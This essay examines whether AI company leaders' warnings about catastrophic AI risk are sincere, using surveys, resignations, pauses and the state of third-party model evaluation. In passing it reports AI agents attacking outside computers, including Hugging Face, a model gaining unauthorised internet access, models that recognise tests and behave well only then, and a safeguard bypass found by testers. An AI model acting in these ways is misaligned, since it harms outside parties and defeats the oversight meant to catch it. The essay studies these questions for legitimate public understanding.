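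One recollection from inside OpenAI suggests that warning about AI and raising money weren't always the same project. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser, and Hedley proposed that OpenAI form a coalition with other laboratories to avoid an arms race. Astral Codex Ten quotes his later account to the New Yorker, in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" Brockman apparently didn't see fear of a catastrophe as OpenAI's fundraising plan. Hedley is only one witness, though, and he sided with Amodei's faction.

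Altman began warning about AI again in 2026. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." OpenAI was then preparing its share offering, but it was also dealing with the consequences of its agents' attacks on outside computers and with staff who were worried about their own work. He therefore had reasons to sound worried that had nothing to do with investors. Because his tone has changed over time, his own statements are weak evidence of which reasons mattered most.

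### Amodei's list of costs

On 21 October 2026, Amodei offered his own evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's draft bill, among other things. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The last column below gives reasons a company with no fear of catastrophe might have made the same decisions.

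| Decision | What it cost, on Amodei's account or by its nature | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Backing California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other state laws | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | The rules might burden rivals |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated biologists, and rivals who advertise looser models | Fear of being sued after an attack |
| Keeping Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity, or a shortage of computing power |
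| Asking for government power to block model releases | Intense criticism | The power might hold back rivals |
| The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 | A serious threat to the company's future | Support from the public and staff |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Chinese rivals get fewer chips |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term business | Its models become harder to copy |
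| Publishing long reports on risk | Staff time | Press coverage |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill |

The biology filters are the most convincing evidence that the concern is sincere. Amodei says that to avoid missing threats, the filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about it. Customers can see this, and they dislike it. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have announced a filter and then made it lenient. Even if the filters are strict because the company fears a lawsuit, it would only expect one if it thought its model could help someone make a weapon.

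Withholding Mythos was also expensive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The lead was certainly short. Constantin notes that by October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic still grew quickly in the meantime. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, and in May investors valued it at two and a half times its February valuation. They knew by then that it had a powerful model that most people couldn't buy. The cost of waiting was whatever extra growth an earlier release would have brought, minus any benefit from the publicity. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic feared what hackers would do with the model, but much weaker evidence about whether the company fears extinction.

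In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to the use of its models for surveillance. The administration threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, said could be devastating for its finances. The episode shows that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company exaggerates future catastrophe, since surveillance is already happening.

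The three items about laws and export controls are even weaker evidence. A company trying to hold back its rivals might well support such measures, so a listener can't use these items to tell whether a company is sincere or seeking regulatory capture.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial and thought none of the decisions was a scheme. He also thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways that weren't obvious to the public.

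Calvin's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and conceded that the letter could have been handled better.

The most damaging item was Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with published goals. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

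Kaplan may be right that a single company that stops would lose its place to a less careful one. But the old policy could have forced Anthropic to make a very large sacrifice at a time it didn't choose. Since dropping that policy, Anthropic has decided for itself which sacrifices to make and when. That makes each one less informative, because a company choosing freely will tend to choose the sacrifices that hurt it least.

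### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused some of its training at least twice in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that in August the company announced a two-week pause and tighter security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

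In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) wrote that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. She called the pause expensive and admirable. She added that outside testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Idle time on a large computing cluster is expensive, so these pauses were more than talk. But almost any company would stop to investigate after its software attacked another business, if only to avoid a lawsuit. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its models and took the problem seriously, but they reveal little about what its executives believe about extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns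 were a good first step, but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

Amodei said Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

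Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave estimates of the slowdown from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, using the models Anthropic already has. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

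Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The forecasters want governments to agree on a much longer pause, so they have their own reasons to find Anthropic's measures too small.

These figures measure how much safer the delay makes the world, but whether the delay is a costly signal depends on how much the company loses. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. Suppose, for illustration, that its next model would have raised revenue by 10%. Launching it six weeks late would then cost about $780 million in sales, which is a lot to lose for the sake of publicity. However, if even half of one percent of the $190 billion rise on 30 November was due to the announcement, shareholders gained more than the lost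 sales in a day. Nobody knows the true share, so nobody can say whether the delay cost Anthropic's owners anything overall.

Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay happened. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage of the essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant deception. *Same Song, New Ticker* made a similar complaint about the missing evidence but argued that something did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

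The delay is therefore a moderate signal. It is stronger than Anthropic's June proposal for a slowdown, which depended on the other leading laboratories taking part. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think the proposal was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." In November Anthropic slowed down by itself, but only weeks after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year before. Moving more than 100 people off the teams that build models may matter more than the six-week delay, and it would be harder to fake, since those people would know.

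### Backlash from investors and the public

Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast and on X that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel an American backlash against AI, particularly against data centres. He asked Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry." Amodei replied that he had discussed benefits and risks about equally, The Indian Express (2026) reported. He blamed the backlash on people's distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Sacks was unpersuaded and repeated the claim about regulatory capture.

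Americans were uneasy by then. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll can't show how much of this came from executives' warnings, and Baker offered no measurement either. People also had job losses, electricity bills and hacking incidents to worry about.

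The warnings also failed to win over the people who agreed with them most. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Baker's complaint doesn't fit well with the idea that alarm helps the whole industry, but it is consistent with alarm helping Anthropic. If people come to fear AI, every company that needs a data centre may face more opposition. The company with the best reputation for caution suffers only part of that harm, and it may attract the customers and recruits who care most about safety. An investor with stakes across the industry would have good reason to object.

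## Do people with no stake in AI companies give the same warnings?

If AI companies warn of catastrophe mainly to make money, people who don't profit from those companies should be much less worried. Such people include academic researchers, scientists who have left industry, and employees who gave something up to quit. Some of them have other reasons to warn of danger, such as grants or a career in AI safety.

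### What AI researchers think

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They split 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

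Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent a more direct question, chosen at random from three. In the table, "catastrophe" stands for the paper's phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What is the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause a catastrophe? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes a catastrophe? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
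| future AI advances cause a catastrophe within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Astral Codex Ten says the survey covered 1,580 researchers and that over half of them gave at least 10%. The paper's sample was larger, and more than half of respondents gave at least 10% only on the question about losing control.

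The second question should have produced a lower figure than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, but it produced a higher one. Different people answered each question, and the wording evidently affected them. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but its figures don't reliably measure how large the danger is.

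Most of the respondents don't sound like campaigners. About 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely."

Their worry also doesn't seem to come from the companies' publicity. Grace's team had asked the first question in the table fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT came out. The median answer then was also 5%, and the mean was 15.7%, although only 149 people answered. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT made AI companies famous and their leaders signed the extinction statement. Yet on the broader question about long-run effects, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

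### Industry staff and academics

Respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. People in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, but correcting for this would change little because the two groups' medians matched. But "industry" covered every kind of company, so the comparison can't show whether staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, who would gain most if alarm raised the value of their shares, were more worried than everyone else.

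For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also emailed doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of the Cambridge AI safety programme that funded his study.

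Field asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Industry respondents were therefore slightly more dismissive than academics, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. But Field's percentages imply only about 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers, and the 0.3-point gap between industry and academics could easily be chance.

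In the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, views a person can hold together without contradiction.

### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. People who knew the idea better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), and familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

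Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. His sample included safety researchers, who know AI safety terms and are worried, so their inclusion would account for some of the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried. Some of the terms are also jargon from a small community, and someone can have good reasons to doubt that AI will resist being switched off without knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence".

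He ran an experiment that might have settled this. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings:

- an explanation of why AI might not do what people want, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older warning about several technologies, by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction, as a comparison.

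People rated the same statements before and after reading. They became very slightly more concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, Russell's explanation might have changed some opinions. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Each person also read only one short passage from a large literature.

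### Who answers surveys

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example, a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among the researchers Grace surveyed. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, but also to differences in the question and to AI progress in the two years between the surveys.

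To reduce this problem, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they paid people $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Only about 10% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, the emails named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out what the survey would ask about.

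Suppose worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others. The true share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would still be about 26% to 34%, instead of 41% to 51%. The share would fall to a few percent only if worried researchers were more than ten times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe because the survey paid respondents and its invitation was vague.

### Hinton, Bengio and the independent sceptics

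Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI full-time. According to Astral Codex Ten, he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, also began campaigning that year and warned of a catastrophic impact from AI.

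Hinton said at the time that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. If frightening people were good for Google's business, he would have had little reason to leave first. Neither man's reputation depends on AI being dangerous, and both are in effect saying that their life's work may turn out to be a disaster. These are good reasons to think they are sincere, but they don't make either man an expert on how societies handle dangerous technology. LeCun, who has the same technical credentials, isn't worried.

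LeCun runs an AI company, but many other sceptics don't. Emily Bender and Ryan Calo, who have criticised talk of extinction since 2023, are university professors. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. About half of the researchers who answered Grace's direct questions put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

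So independent experts disagree with each other about as much as people in the industry do. A profit motive can't explain why a professor in Montreal is alarmed and a professor in Princeton isn't. Scott Alexander claimed on Astral Codex Ten that unaffiliated experts are just as concerned as company staff. Surveys roughly support this, but they also roughly support the claim that unaffiliated experts are just as sceptical.

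### People who quit

Former employees know more about the companies than professors do. Some also gave up money to speak, which makes their statements more informative than if they had given up nothing. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a research nonprofit. He later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50/50.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Astral Codex Ten reports that he refused, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, which they already owned, but Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused. Someone who thought the danger was a sales pitch would have had little reason to risk $2 million for the right to talk about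 it, unless he had a grudge against the company. Kokotajlo went on to start the AI Futures Project, which later estimated how little Anthropic's training delay would slow dangerous capabilities.

He is also hostile to the companies' own warnings. In September 2026 he complained that they were redirecting the political will to act on the danger. If warnings about AI were a corporate campaign, it would be odd for one of the best-known people giving them to accuse the companies of weakening them.

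### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The political will Kokotajlo had in mind owed a lot to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

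Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt," according to the text in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than public ones because there are no customers to impress, but outsiders have to rely on Coxon's account of what he heard.

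Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners, and that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. If he were inventing a scandal, he would probably have accused the company of more.

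Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI, a company that investors reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Robert Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him that month whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon called them "blood money" but said he liked money. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

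If alarm raises the value of AI companies, Coxon stood to gain from his own warning until he made that promise. But he was asking for political action to slow the companies down, which would probably have lowered the value of his shares. He also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to quit and might go back to an AI company. He gave up something by resigning, but less than the first headlines suggested.

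### Colleagues and a communications firm

Within a day, Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct about what insiders believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on the way to one.

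Hubinger has a stake because he works for Anthropic, and such frankness suits a company that wants to be known for honesty about risk. But it would be a strange way to promote the company, because its head of alignment research was telling the public that Anthropic's care might not be enough.

Critics then questioned how spontaneous Coxon's campaign was. Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that the communications firm DEY. had been arranging media appearances for him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, and Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics. Coxon answered "Not at all"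 when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

If the report is right, that answer was misleading, which is a reason to be more careful with claims that rest on Coxon's word alone, such as what executives say in private. The email concerned an interview the day after his post, so the firm could either have planned the campaign with him or offered its help once the post had spread. Asianet Newsable notes that the report doesn't show his warnings were made up. Professional publicity also doesn't change what he gave up at Anthropic, or that Hubinger agreed with him.

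### Donors, friends and careers

People without shares in an AI company can have other reasons to warn about AI, such as money from donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has paid for a large part of the world's research on AI safety, and it funded Grace's survey. A researcher who lives on such grants has a reason to keep donors worried. Some donors have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives heavily to safety research, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it too.

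Both men were supporting work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so their investments can't have caused their initial worry. If grants were the main cause of alarm among researchers, the alarm should be concentrated among those who receive them. Safety researchers were far more worried than anyone else in Field's survey, though people who are already worried are more likely to choose that job. But most of Grace's respondents simply worked on AI, and over a third of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Her team also registered its analysis plan in advance and published its questions, which limited how much a funder could have influenced the results.

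A shared social circle is harder to rule out. Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and the head of Open Philanthropy for their help. One of her co-authors, Jan Brauner, also wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and 22 others. Amodei was debating the subject with Yudkowsky in 2013. People who worry about the same problem tend to meet, so these links aren't sinister. But if ten people are worried because they heard the same argument from the same friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgments.

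Grace's survey is useful because it reached thousands of people outside that circle, but many AI researchers haven't studied the arguments closely. Those who know the arguments best often belong to the circle, so people who are both well informed and independent are hard to find.

People's careers can also depend on their warnings. Kokotajlo's organisation would have much less to do if the danger went away, and Bengio now runs a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. Coxon has said he plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety. These jobs almost certainly pay less than the ones they could get at a leading AI company, so money is a poor explanation for their choices. Attention and a sense of importance might be better ones. Sceptics can build careers on their position as well. Bender co-wrote a book called *The AI Con*, so it would be awkward for her to say now that the technology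 is dangerous.

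## How are the companies' claims of danger published and checked?

Outsiders find it hard to judge how dangerous frontier models are, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer tests its own new model and reports some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Outside evaluators may get a few days with the model before release. After that, anyone can test the public version.

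### The developer's own tests

Researchers test a model by giving it questions or staged situations and studying what it does. Some tests measure abilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes two weaknesses that can distort the results in opposite directions.

One problem is that the test situations are artificial. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to know whether a result means much outside the test. A model might do something alarming in a contrived story that it would never do in real use, so a report on such tests can exaggerate the danger.

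Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and they may behave well only for that reason. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching them. Critics can fairly object to the tests' contrived stories, but the same tests may miss dangerous behaviour that a model hides, and nobody knows which error is larger. Some results are reassuring. Mallen thinks there is strong evidence that today's models don't cheat on tasks to serve some longer-term goal.

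At this stage the developer chooses the tests, runs them and keeps the records. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who said that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

### System cards and threat reports

The developer also decides what the public learns. System cards often give few details of how the company reached its results, and Conrad Stosz, the former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now." The developer controls what is published of outside testers' findings, too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports these findings in its system cards "where possible and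 relevant."

Suppose a developer tests its model in 50 invented scenarios and the model behaves badly in one. The developer might describe only that one if it wanted publicity, or only the other 49 if it worried about lawsuits. Either report would be accurate but misleading, and readers couldn't tell unless the developer said how many scenarios it had tried.

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe how criminals or governments have misused their models. These are even harder to check. Anthropic, for example, said that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. A victim could confirm a break-in, but the evidence that the intruders used the tool is mostly in Anthropic's own records of its customers.

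### Outside tests before release

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how much readers of a system card still have to take on trust. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model's hacking abilities and the safeguards meant to keep criminals from using them. Its experts found a general way around the safeguards in six hours.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testing programme had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious attack of this kind. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test that version. The public therefore had independent evidence of the model's dangerous abilities, but only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

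Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's later model Astra in five business days. It narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but ended up with only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators put up with this because the AI companies "have all the bargaining power."

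The companies also have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says protects confidential information and catches factual errors. Several evaluators have published detailed reports after such a review. But one extract makes the terms of the contract itself confidential, so a tester who signed it couldn't tell readers what they had agreed to leave out.

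### Testing the public version

After a release, outsiders can check a company's claims without asking permission to publish. They still face obstacles:

- The public version usually has safeguards that hide some of the abilities the company measured. If a company restricts a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, most researchers can't test it at all.
- A model's performance also depends on the tools and software around it, as OpenAI explains in its advice on evaluation reports. If an outsider fails to reproduce a result, the company may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have used a weaker setup.
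- People who look for flaws in ordinary software have legal protections that AI testers lacked in 2024, according to Freedom to Tinker.

Claims about a released model's abilities are therefore the easiest to check, and claims about models a company keeps private are among the hardest.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

UK AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so they don't need the companies' money, but they rely on the companies to submit models voluntarily. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI's agreements with both as voluntary. CAISI also faces political pressure, because it belongs to an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax.

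Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers also hire outside evaluators, but doesn't require it.

Most of the other well-known evaluators are nonprofits. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline the payment. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its staff are personally close to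 people at the companies.

Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether. NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who used to work on nuclear plants, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

### The proposal for embedded evaluators

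In his September 2026 essay, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. A company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or rivals. An evaluator inside the company can see that material and tell the public what conclusions it supports. Readers still can't check the evidence themselves, but they can rely on the judgment of someone who doesn't own shares in the company.

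Andrew Strait, who had recently left UK AISI, told the Associated Press, in the report published by the Los Angeles Times, that AI testing lacks the universal standards that restaurants, finance and aviation have. Stosz objected that the companies would choose their own evaluators and set the terms of their audits. He was unsure what "embedded" meant, and wondered whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent.

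Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture already had a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised evaluators editorial freedom. Yet as late as 5 October, both were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Both worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable,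 but commercially important information can also be relevant to safety.

Companies that praise oversight in public and resist it in private are doing what the deferral claim predicts. However, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October, days before Reuters published its story.

A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

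OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire examines models' inner workings. The table compares these arrangements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or model architecture |
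| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
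| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks; can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complaining that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,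 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily picked four credible evaluators, but he noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

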